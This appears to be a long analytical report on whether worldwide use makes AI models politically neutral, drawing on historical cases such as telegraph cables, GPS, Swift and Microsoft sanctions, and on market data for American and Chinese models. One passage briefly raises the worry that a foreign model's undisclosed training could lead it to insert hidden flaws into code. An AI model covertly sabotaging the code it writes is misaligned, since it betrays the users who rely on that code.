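# Does worldwide use make an AI system politically neutral?

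## What it would mean for an AI system to lose its national identity

A few companies in the United States and China develop most of the AI models used around the world. One view holds that worldwide use makes a model a general tool, no more American or Chinese than a calculator. The opposing view is that the model remains an instrument of its home state, the country whose law governs its developer.

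Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims and looks for fraud in them, is an example of ordinary use. According to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, Curacel uses GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, for coding, data extraction, classification and some customer requests. It sends more complex or sensitive work to Western models. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) reports that Curacel uses Chinese models because they did comparable work on high-volume tasks for less money. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in that story, but the Radio France Internationale report also concludes that African firms care less about a model's country than about its price and its performance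 on the task.

Curacel's staff can settle a claim without thinking about Beijing. Whether GLM is politically neutral there depends on things they would rarely notice, such as what text Zhipu trained it on, which answers Zhipu rewarded, and whose computers it runs on.

### How a model is made, and where a country can leave a trace

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write, translate, classify or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its development as a series of overlapping stages, and a country can influence the model at nearly every stage.

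Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the open internet. In some languages, governments publish a good deal of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training models, for news articles from a list of state media outlets and found 118 million, in 114 languages. State media made up 17.8% of all the web text in Uyghur. A developer in California who wants a model to know Uyghur will therefore collect a fair amount of state writing without having chosen to, so the data can carry traces of a government other than the developer's own.

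The next stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model over weeks or months and adjust its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Governments can influence this stage by controlling who may buy the chips, but this affects the model's capabilities more than its politics.

Developers have the most room for deliberate choice in post-training, the later stage in which they shape how a model answers and what it declines. They give the model sample answers to imitate, then reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They have to decide what a good answer about Taiwan or abortion looks like, and whether the model should give one at all. Refusals often result from these decisions, and the people who make the decisions work for a company under one country's law. Developers also use distillation, which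 means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model comes from another country, the new model can pick up some of its habits.

The provider then puts the model inside a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several OpenAI models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Such systems usually include standing instructions from the provider, which the model receives along with the user's question, and filters that block some questions or answers. These are separate from the model's weights, so a provider under pressure can change them without new training.

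How a model is released determines who can change it afterwards. The provider of a hosted model runs it on its own servers, where it receives users' questions and can update the model, close it to some countries or switch it off. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. A downloaded copy does not include the filters on the provider's servers, but it retains whatever the model learned in training. Running it takes chips, servers and skilled staff, and as allAfrica points out, dependence then shifts to the suppliers of hardware and cloud services. If a Nigerian bank runs a Chinese open-weight model on servers rented from an American company, the Chinese government cannot cut off the bank's access, but the American government could.

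Developers can also stop releasing their models openly, so a customer who builds on one open version has no guarantee that the next will be open. Chinese media have promoted open models as a way for developing countries to avoid "hegemonic" American closed ones. But according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South*, the latest Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are closed and available only by subscription. Other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have continued to release open models.

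### Three senses of political identity

People who call a model "Chinese" or "American" may mean any of three things. Perceived origin is the country users believe the model comes from and what they conclude from that. Encoded politics is the values, factual framings and refusals in the model's output. Jurisdictional control is the home state's legal power to restrict, alter or cut off the model, or to obtain its users' data.

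A model can escape its home country's jurisdictional control and still keep its encoded politics. The Ugandan system Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Its developers built it on the Chinese model Qwen, which handled Ugandan languages better than the American models they tried. Sunflower is a separate model that they trained further themselves, so the Chinese government cannot switch it off. Even so, allAfrica reports that it gave answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions.

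A model's perceived origin can vanish just as easily. In March 2026 Rakuten (2026), a Japanese internet company, announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion parameters, or weights, optimised for Japanese. Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" without further detail and listed itself as the developer on the download page. Less than a day later, according to the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc, users noticed that the model's configuration file gave its type as DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. Until then, customers had good reason to think the model was Japanese. The discovery did not change the weights, which still contained whatever DeepSeek's training had put there, except what Rakuten's own training had changed.

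A model can also keep its national label after its developer loses control of it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert on companies that cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. Some of these companies would run the model on their own machines, and their engineers know that weights alone cannot send anything back to the developer. Willison attributes the problem to secret training data, because customers who cannot inspect it cannot rule out that the model will put hidden flaws in the code it writes. That worry has some basis, so concern about a model's origin is more than prejudice, but customers are still guessing about its encoded politics and security because they have no way to check.

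The politics encoded in a model also need not match its home government's. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' positions with countries' votes at the United Nations and warns that sovereignty "cannot be inferred from ownership alone". A domestic firm's model can differ widely from its own state's positions, and a foreign model can be close to them on one issue and far from them on another. A model with strong political leanings, though not neutral, may therefore be of no use to its government.

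### Two claims about wide use

The claim that wide use makes a model neutral starts with how customers see it. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* argues that many buyers have begun to treat AI as a commodity. Airbnb's customer service agent draws on 13 models, including Qwen. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, has reportedly incorporated versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi, and most of its users would never notice. People who use a product daily come to judge it by how well it works and think less about which country it came from.

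Local adaptation adds to the effect. *Sunflower* (2025) claims the best available translation for 24 of Uganda's 31 languages. It argues that any country could follow the same steps, and it expresses hope for many small models from local communities instead of one central system. Njaaga's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* describes Kenyan researchers who want African governments to treat Chinese models as a foundation for homegrown systems. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, told Xinhua that he tailored a Chinese model with a million local files to make a legal search tool, and that he spent about $25,000 developing and maintaining it. He put the cost of using Claude, from the American company Anthropic, at more than a million dollars. On the neutralising view, a model adapted with this much local material belongs to the place where it was adapted.

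Sellers have a motive too, because a company that wants customers in Lagos, Jakarta and Berlin loses business when its model offends them or parrots a government they distrust. Sunflower's developers turned to a Google model for another project after the answers about China, and losing business this way should push a seller towards the middle. Leading models are also not purely national products. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that the most advanced ones rely on data from around the world, cross-border cloud infrastructure and shared open-source work.

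Those who think wide use politicises a model see the same customers as dependent. Lemma, an economist at the Overseas Development Institute in London, told *African Business* (*Caution urged as Chinese AI takes root in Africa*, 2025) that China intends its commercial expansion to bring influence over the political structures of the countries where it invests. The US also faces suspicion. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford memo from a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, records that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, people abroad worried mainly about an American "kill switch". The memo links such fears to the demand for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to make its own choices about AI, which need not mean building everything at home. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) goes further and argues that as AI improves with each generation, it becomes an instrument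 of national power, and states compete over it as they do over other such instruments.

The politicising claim also concerns values. A model that helps to draft policy papers or procurement advice in fifty countries brings its default judgments into all of them. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* argues that those defaults can affect which options look legitimate or moderate. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with little supervision. Rival governments hold incompatible ideas about how to govern AI, and the paper argues that those ideas end up in the objectives of the agents that companies install. Wanting to please every customer may not help a developer much here, because it can only correct a slant that it notices.

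Both sides can cite the fact that some Cursor users don't know they are using Kimi, a Chinese model. That is good evidence that a model's origin no longer matters to customers, but the Lowy Institute article suggests that this invisibility may be China's greatest advantage.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether customers can switch suppliers. Stanford sets out two possible futures. In the first, a handful of companies with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, pull far ahead, and an American-led system gains great leverage over everyone who needs them. In the second, open-weight models stay good enough for most purposes and countries can mix suppliers, as Curacel does. The politicising claim is much more plausible in the first future, and the neutralising claim in the second. But even a country with a free choice of suppliers could still import their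 politics.

### What each claim predicts

| Evidence | If wide use neutralises | If wide use politicises |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier technologies | Home states lost their hold as foreign use spread | Home states turned foreign use into leverage, above all in conflicts |
| Usage records | Customers move between countries' models for price and quality | Customers become locked in, or governments steer them towards a political camp |
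| Opinion surveys | Regular users' trust stops following their opinion of the home state | Trust follows opinion of the home state even among regular users |
| Experiments that change only the country label | The label matters little, least of all to experienced users | The same answer earns a different rating under a different flag |
| Audits of values | Home-country leanings shrink in newer and locally adapted versions | Those leanings persist, and users abroad receive them too |
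| Audits of refusals and framing | Gaps on the home state's sensitive topics close | The gaps survive in foreign languages and on foreign servers |
| Acts of governments | Home states treat models as ordinary exports | Home states restrict, direct or claim models, more so as foreign use grows |

Some of these tests distinguish the two claims much better than others. Heavy use alone supports neither claim, because both assume it. Usage records become informative when a price changes, a better rival appears or a political scare breaks out, because they then show who switches to another system.

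Surveys and label experiments provide evidence about perceived origin, and their results can weaken the neutralising claim more than the politicising claim. If a Chinese or American label still sways people after years of daily use, familiarity has not had the effect that advocates of the neutralising claim expect. If the label stops mattering, the politicising claim loses little, because a government can still cut off users who have forgotten where their model comes from. The experiments give clearer evidence than the surveys. People who tell a pollster that they distrust Chinese AI may be thinking of its quality or how it handles their data, but if two groups rate an identical answer differently under different flags, the difference must come from the flag.

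An audit that questions a model once can show that it leans a certain way politically. To learn whether foreign use has weakened that leaning, a researcher has to compare successive versions of the model, or compare the original with a local adaptation. The leaning counts as evidence that the model is an instrument of its home state only if it matches that state's own.

Comparing AI with earlier technologies is a looser test. The buyer of an imported tractor keeps it even if relations between the two countries worsen, so a tractor is a fair comparison for a downloaded model but a poor one for a hosted model, which can be cut off. If a home government cuts off foreign users even once, that proves it has the power and is willing to use it, but years without a cut-off may mean only that it has had no reason to.

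## What happened to the national identity of earlier technologies

Several earlier technologies started in one country and spread to most of the world. Five of them later caused political disputes, so they show what can make people care again about where a technology came from. These five are a biased sample, because people write far more about disputes than about decades without them. Linux and the open standards of the web have caused much less trouble, so they are a useful comparison.

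### British telegraph cables

In 1914 Britain had the world's most advanced undersea telegraph network. It extended across the empire, and private companies ran much of it. A newspaper report of 11 August 1914 in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, traces the cables of the Eastern Company and its sister firm from Britain through Malta and Aden to India, and on to Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia. In peacetime, a merchant in Shanghai who wired London bought a service from a company and had little reason to think about the British state. But according to the Naval Submarine League, the General Post Office and the Royal Navy agreed on a plan to cut five major German cables in the English Channel, and the Eastern group agreed to stockpile cable and station repair ships around the empire.

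The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* reports that the cable ship Alert left Dover early on 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, and that its crew cut almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world within hours. Censors had meanwhile taken up posts at British cable stations from Cornwall to Hong Kong, and they handled 80 million messages during the war. Without their own cables, the Germans had to send messages over lines that Britain could monitor. Britain intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, which set out a German plan to offer American territory to Mexico and helped bring the United States into the war.

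Germany had tried to escape this dependence. It had its own cables, but British ships destroyed them, and crews later pulled some up and relaid them for Allied use, according to Wikiwand's *CS Telconia*. Germany also tried to develop wireless, according to *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. In November 1914 a German force attacked the British cable station on Cocos Island and cut a fake cable that the staff had made. The British network ran almost without interruption throughout the war, which the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford attributes to spare routes and naval superiority.

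### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman see the British cables as a precedent for a modern pattern they call weaponized interdependence. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a book about the idea, Drezner (2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can use its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

In this theory, a network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. If each newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, a few nodes, called hubs, end up with most of the ties. A service may also become more valuable as more people use it, and routing everything through a hub is often cheapest. Businesses build hubs for these reasons, without any political purpose. Customers who dislike a hub cannot easily leave, because the people they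 deal with would have to leave too.

A government can collect the information that passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government can watch a network's users or cut them off only under certain conditions. The network must be centralised, unlike the world oil market, which Farrell and Newman say has no single point of control. The government must have physical or legal power over the hub, and if hubs lie in several countries, their governments may have to act together. The government also needs laws and agencies that allow it to give companies orders, and domestic opposition or privacy law may stop it. Farrell and Newman therefore expected that the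 United States and the European Union, when they agreed, could watch users of the main bank messaging network and cut them off. They expected the United States to be able to watch internet users on its own, but not to cut them off, because it lacked the domestic institutions to do so.

Farrell and Newman were arguing against a liberal view in international relations, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. It holds that dependence usually runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out as new hubs appear. Farrell and Newman call their two case histories a "plausibility probe". They picked sectors in which a dominant hub had already formed, so the histories cannot show how often hubs form or how often governments leave them alone.

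### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System (GPS), satellites whose signals let a receiver calculate its position. For years it deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability, and kept full accuracy for the American military. Civilians adopted GPS anyway. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), an American government fact sheet, reported more than 4 million users worldwide and a market of $8 billion.

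On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal that civil accuracy improved from about 100 metres to 10 metres or better. In 2007 the US government ordered its next generation of satellites without the blurring feature. This is the best historical evidence for the claim that wide use neutralises a technology. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) called GPS a "global utility" and justified the change partly by the interests of users around the world. But he also said that the United States had shown it could deny the signal region by region when its security was under threat. Foreign and commercial use helped persuade the United States to stop blurring the signal for everyone, but by then it had a more selective way to restrict access.

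The European Union was already planning a system of its own. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed satellites that would be compatible with GPS but independent of it, at a cost of 2.2 to 2.9 billion euros. The Commission argued that without them Europe would not control the systems its transport safety depended on. It also feared that a provider with a near-monopoly could later raise charges, and that European companies would miss a market worth perhaps 40 billion euros a year by 2005. It had asked the United States about sharing control of GPS, but the Americans had refused, mainly for military reasons.

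Many Americans did not believe the security argument. A paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, put the likelihood of a GPS shut-off for Europe at nil and described suspicions that Europe really wanted commercial advantage. The Commission's own list of reasons gives that suspicion some support. But CORDIS's *No need for Galileo, says USA* reports that the United States said it would oppose anything that weakened its ability to deny positioning signals to enemies in a crisis. Frost (2002) reported in the newspaper *European Voice* that European officials would try to reassure Washington by offering to jam or shut down Galileo's signals in certain regions during American military operations.

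China built its own system, BeiDou, with a more direct conflict with the United States in mind. The Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* (2024) traces it to the first Gulf War, when the American military's dominance stunned Chinese officials. In 1993 a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, spent 24 days stranded in the Indian Ocean after the United States accused it of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran, and China alleged that the Americans had jammed its GPS. Work on BeiDou began the next year. In Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired officer said that the army lost track of two of the three missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996, and blamed the loss of GPS. The South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its humiliation in 1996* treats American interference as only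 a suggestion. BeiDou had been under development for two years when the missiles were fired, so the incident can at most have strengthened a decision that China had already made.

BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, has covered the whole world since 2020. Pakistan gained full access to its military-grade data in 2018, and the Belfer Center's *China's BeiDou* warns that states that rely on the system may become more vulnerable to the Chinese government. For civilians, though, competition between navigation systems has made their origin matter less. The United States and China agreed in 2017 to make some of their civil signals interoperable, and an ordinary phone now combines signals from several systems, so its map still works if one government withdraws its signal.

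### Swift and financial sanctions

Swift is the messaging network through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a system being built by the bank that later became Citibank. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London, which makes Swift the most deliberate attempt at neutrality among these cases. According to Farrell and Newman, it grew from 22 countries in 1977 to more than 200 countries and some 11,000 institutions in 2016. For most of that time, few people outside banking had heard of it.

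In 1992 an international body against money laundering asked Swift for access to its records. Swift refused and compared itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury decided it could compel the company with subpoenas, which Swift found especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then searched the data in secret for years. European politicians protested when they found out, but their governments mostly accepted the arrangement as long as the Americans shared the results.

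In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed language that would have allowed sanctions on Swift if it kept serving Iranian banks. The EU banned such services in March, and Swift disconnected the banks. Swift reconnected many of them in January 2016, after a nuclear agreement in which Iran had made ending the ban a priority. When the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, the EU opposed a new cut-off, but Swift suspended some Iranian banks anyway. Swift says on its website that it acted to protect the stability of the global financial system. Farrell and Newman attribute the suspension to the threat of American sanctions. If they are right, a foreign government with enough leverage over a company can get its way even when the company's home authorities object.

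Swift (2022) described itself as a "global and politically neutral cooperative" in the notice that announced the disconnection of seven Russian and three Belarusian organisations after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It disconnected more in June 2022 and in 2025. Swift considers this consistent with its neutrality because governments choose the targets and, as a Belgian company, it has to obey EU law. Its neutrality describes its own intentions and does not protect a bank that the EU has listed. The central banks of Russia and China both belong to the forum through which central banks discuss Swift's oversight, but Russia's membership did not protect its banks either.

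Russia had started its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, after an earlier round of sanctions, and the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) lists SPFS participants in China and Iran. China's CIPS is much larger, but Payment Expert's *The global payment race beyond SWIFT* (2026) reports that many CIPS participants still use Swift's messaging for part of the transaction. Unlike a navigation system, which is useful to its first user as soon as the satellites are up, a new bank network is useful only once other banks have joined.

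### American internet services after Snowden

The internet became centralised, for the reasons Farrell and Newman give, even though it was expected to resist control. Its protocols find a new route when one is blocked, and Bill Clinton was among those who thought governments could not master it. But roughly 300 cables carry 97% of intercontinental traffic, and most users gathered around a few American companies. American law helped by shielding those companies from liability for what their users posted. One estimate, which is hard to check, had 70% of the world's web traffic passing through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. Yet someone in Berlin with a Gmail account in 2012 probably thought of it simply as email, not as an American service.

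In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, released documents that described how the agency used this position. Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel American technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. The agency also copied traffic in bulk with the help of telephone companies such as AT&T, and intercepted the data Google sent between countries to keep its copies in sync. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, described the advantage by saying, "This is a home game for us." British intelligence also tapped cables, and the BBC notes that modern cables often follow the routes of the imperial telegraph.

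The United States mostly refrained from using the chokepoint, and even wrote exceptions into its sanctions so that technology companies could support open communication in Iran. Farrell and Newman attribute this restraint partly to law, since the government had few legal ways to make internet companies shut others out, and partly to interest. Officials thought an open internet spread American values and products, and they could hardly tell other governments not to interfere with it while using it for pressure themselves.

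After the disclosures, the United States limited some surveillance, mainly of its own citizens, and issued a directive to reassure its allies. In 2016 it gave up its contract with ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, and with it an implicit veto that other governments had long resented. So foreign objections did change American policy on one part of the network. Few countries built replacements for the American services. China had already shut out the main American platforms and developed its own, but it used state power on a scale that small states and democracies would struggle to match. European governments also relied on American surveillance data for their own security.

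These government reactions do not establish whether foreign customers spent less with American companies or searched the web more cautiously afterwards. Nor would a forecast of lost sales, which records only what an analyst expected. The Northern Virginia estimate in Farrell and Newman's history is one indirect clue. It dates from 2016, three years after the disclosures, so any customers who left had not ended the concentration of traffic in the United States.

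### Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

Microsoft's software is so common in offices that many people hardly think of it as foreign. Two disputes in 2025 changed that for the organisations involved.

In February President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported court staff's claim that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (copy on the Nexa mailing list, 2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial was about the court as an institution and did not settle what happened to Khan's account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended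 any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft said it stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan.

Microsoft's explanation then changed. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, one of its senior directors, told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this testimony, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. It is still unclear who made the final decision, but both sides agree that Khan lost his account after the United States sanctioned him.

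The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) puts the number of workstations at about 1,800. The new supplier, ZenDiS, belongs entirely to the German state, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). The court has therefore exchanged an American supplier for a German one, which makes sense because Germany is a member of the court and the United States is not. openDesk's code is also open, so the court could keep using it without ZenDiS. The move is incomplete, since the court was looking to renew an add-on for Microsoft SharePoint in August 2026, according to its procurement notice *Nintex for SharePoint on Premise Subscription Edition (renewal)* (2026).

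The second dispute arose from EU sanctions, not American ones. Nayara Energy is an Indian company with about 8% of India's oil refining capacity. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. According to S&P Global, Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules and cut it off from its own data.

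Nayara turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff, and sued in the Delhi High Court. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored service two days later, before the next hearing. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continued service with the EU. Nayara presented the outcome as a ruling in its favour, but Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the company withdrew its petition once service resumed. The refinery also cut its output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the software outage does not seem to have caused it.

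For an Indian customer, then, the risk came from Brussels as well as Washington. A global company has to obey the law in every large market where it operates, so governments other than its own can affect its users. The Indian court may also have helped restore the service, although Microsoft did not say so.

### Technologies that stayed quiet

Linus Torvalds began Linux, a free operating system, as a student in Finland in 1991. The web began at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which put its web software into the public domain in 1993. Both spread at least as widely as Swift or GPS. Most of their users could not say where they came from, and no government has used them as a weapon on a comparable scale. The ICC sought support for two versions of Linux in its *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026), while the court was trying to depend less on American suppliers.

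"Weaponized Interdependence" offers a good explanation for why Linux and the web have caused little political dispute. Anyone can copy Linux, change it and keep using it, and a user's data does not have to pass through a central Linux server. The web's standards are published rules for how pages and browsers work, so a government cannot withdraw them from a country that already follows them. Governments did fight for years over the domain name system, a central point of the web that ICANN manages.

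In October 2024 the developers who maintain the core of Linux removed about a dozen Russians from their list of maintainers to comply with sanctions. The home state's law could therefore determine who took part in the central project, but Russian users kept their copies and could go on changing them.

### How well the theory holds up

The cases partly support both sides of the older debate. GPS developed much as Keohane and Nye would expect. The United States had a dominant system, others built their own, and civilians can now use them together. Swift did not follow this pattern, even though Russia and China had strong reasons to replace it. The difference is how much a user loses by leaving, which is very little for a phone that switches satellites and a great deal for a bank whose partners all stay with Swift.

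Another objection is that coercion defeats itself because it gives others a reason to leave. Farrell and Newman largely accept this. They quote Vladimir Putin's 2014 warning that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and they take up Drezner's argument that the serious danger for the United States would be its allies leaving, since they can build alternatives. The ICC's move to German software is a small step of that kind, but like CIPS it is slow and partial, so a government that cuts someone off may keep most of its leverage for years.

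Farrell and Newman's theory explains the role of companies less well. In their account, businesses build hubs and governments use them, but several of these cut-offs depended on a company's own judgment. Swift chose to suspend Iranian banks in 2018, and Nayara accused Microsoft of reading the EU's rules too broadly. Microsoft also disabled some cloud and AI services for Israel's defence ministry after an internal review supported parts of a report in *The Guardian*. A customer can therefore lose a service even if no government orders it.

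The Khan dispute also gives some reason to doubt Farrell and Newman's 2019 prediction that the United States could watch internet users but not easily cut them off. Ordinary sanctions law seems to have been enough to cut one official off from his email. Cutting off a country would be a much larger step, but the legal barrier looks lower than it did in 2019.

### What carries over to AI

| Technology | Did users stop noticing its origin? | What made the origin matter again | What other states built |
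|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraph cables | Commercial customers mostly did; governments did not | War in 1914 | German cables, which Britain cut, and wireless |
| GPS | Civilians did | Fear of a shut-off, and the American refusal to share control | Galileo and BeiDou, both global |
| Swift | Outside banking, few ever noticed it | Secret American searches, then sanctions on Iran and Russia | SPFS and CIPS, which have not replaced it |
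| American internet services | Mostly | The Snowden disclosures in 2013 | Chinese platforms; little elsewhere |
| Microsoft services | Mostly | American and EU sanctions in 2025 | openDesk, from a company that the German state owns |
| Linux and web standards | Yes | Little, apart from the Russian maintainers in 2024 | Little need, because anyone can copy them |

Both effects can occur with a hosted model. Some of the questions its provider receives will be as revealing as a bank's payment messages, and the provider's home state can order it to cut users off, as the withdrawal of two American models in June 2026 showed. Its customers are in a position much like Nayara's.

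Lock-in is probably weaker for AI models, though. A bank needs Swift because other banks use it, but an insurance company in Lagos can change its model without asking anyone else to. As long as several countries offer good models, the market looks more like satellite navigation, where a user who loses one system can fall back on another. Falling back still depends on having prepared for the switch. Nayara quickly found a new email provider, but its complaint was about data it could no longer reach.

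A downloaded model is closer to Linux, but programmers can read Linux's code line by line and remove what they don't like. A customer who has all of a model's weights still cannot tell by reading them how the model will describe Taiwan.

None of the earlier technologies had anything like encoded politics. British censors could read or stop a telegram, but the cable did not determine its content. A GPS position is either right or wrong, and a user can check it against Galileo. These cases are therefore a good guide to jurisdictional control and a fair guide to how people forget a product's origin, but they offer no precedent for a product that can leave its home state's control and still give answers that reflect that state's politics.

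## Whether people and firms use foreign models regardless of origin

Outside China, most people who use a chatbot use an American one. Developers, who connect models to their own software and usually pay by the amount of text, have moved heavily towards Chinese models.

### Chatbots

The broadest country-by-country comparison comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, used estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb to track visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. Total monthly visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. The Chinese share jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell to about 7% by August. Visits to American sites kept growing,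 which suggests that many people tried DeepSeek without giving up ChatGPT. Ermut (2026), in *LLM Market Share*, also puts the Chinese share of web visits at about 7% in November 2025.

Counts of web visits leave out phone apps, downloaded copies and models that other software calls through an application programming interface (API). Omitting downloads understates the use of Chinese models, because many DeepSeek and Qwen models are open-weight, while the main models behind ChatGPT and Claude are not. Similarweb also keeps its sampling method private, so Wang and Siler-Evans could not check it for bias.

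App figures show a similar pattern. According to ifeng's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report on data from the analytics company Sensor Tower, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the AI assistant market at the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7%, Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, and DeepSeek less than 5%.

Meta AI also had less than 5% in that count, yet Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot, April 2026* (2026) ranks Meta first worldwide, with 1.2 billion monthly users. The results probably differ because Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and analysts disagree on whether using it there counts as using an AI app. Counterpoint's figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek add up to about a billion monthly users, with some people counted more than once. Most of them are probably in China. A World Bank paper found that several Chinese chatbots drew more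 than 90% of their traffic from China, and that Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, drew 69% from Europe.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the countries that belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, 28% of the population on average visited one of the three in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. The OECD left out other chatbots because almost everyone who used them also used one of these three. People in these countries who use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, therefore usually use an American one too.

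OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users are spreading across more regions. It covers only individual plans, not business accounts, and has no figures for rivals.

### Models that developers choose

Developers download open-weight models mainly from a site called Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 of the best-known open language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to the American models' 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

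The lead had changed hands once before. Mistral's models dominated after ChatGPT appeared, then Meta's Llama 3 put the United States ahead in 2024, and Qwen and DeepSeek followed. Europe's share of new derivatives, the models people make by adapting an existing one, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while China's reached 70%. Developers did not leave Mistral because of a dispute with France. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models had been better than the best American ones since late 2024. They argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people tend to pick the best open model available.

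American developers can still win these users back. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with what is normal for a model of its size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times that level, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 fell well short of it. Users on Hugging Face also don't stay with one model for long, as engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average (Hugging Face, 2026).

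Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's file, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which automated systems tend to fetch. Lambert and Brand, Hugging Face, and a Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder all put Chinese models ahead, but the size of the lead depends on which models and months are counted. Hugging Face puts the Chinese share of downloads at 41% over the past year. The Stanford analysis puts it at 17.1%, against 15.8% for American models, in the year to August 2025.

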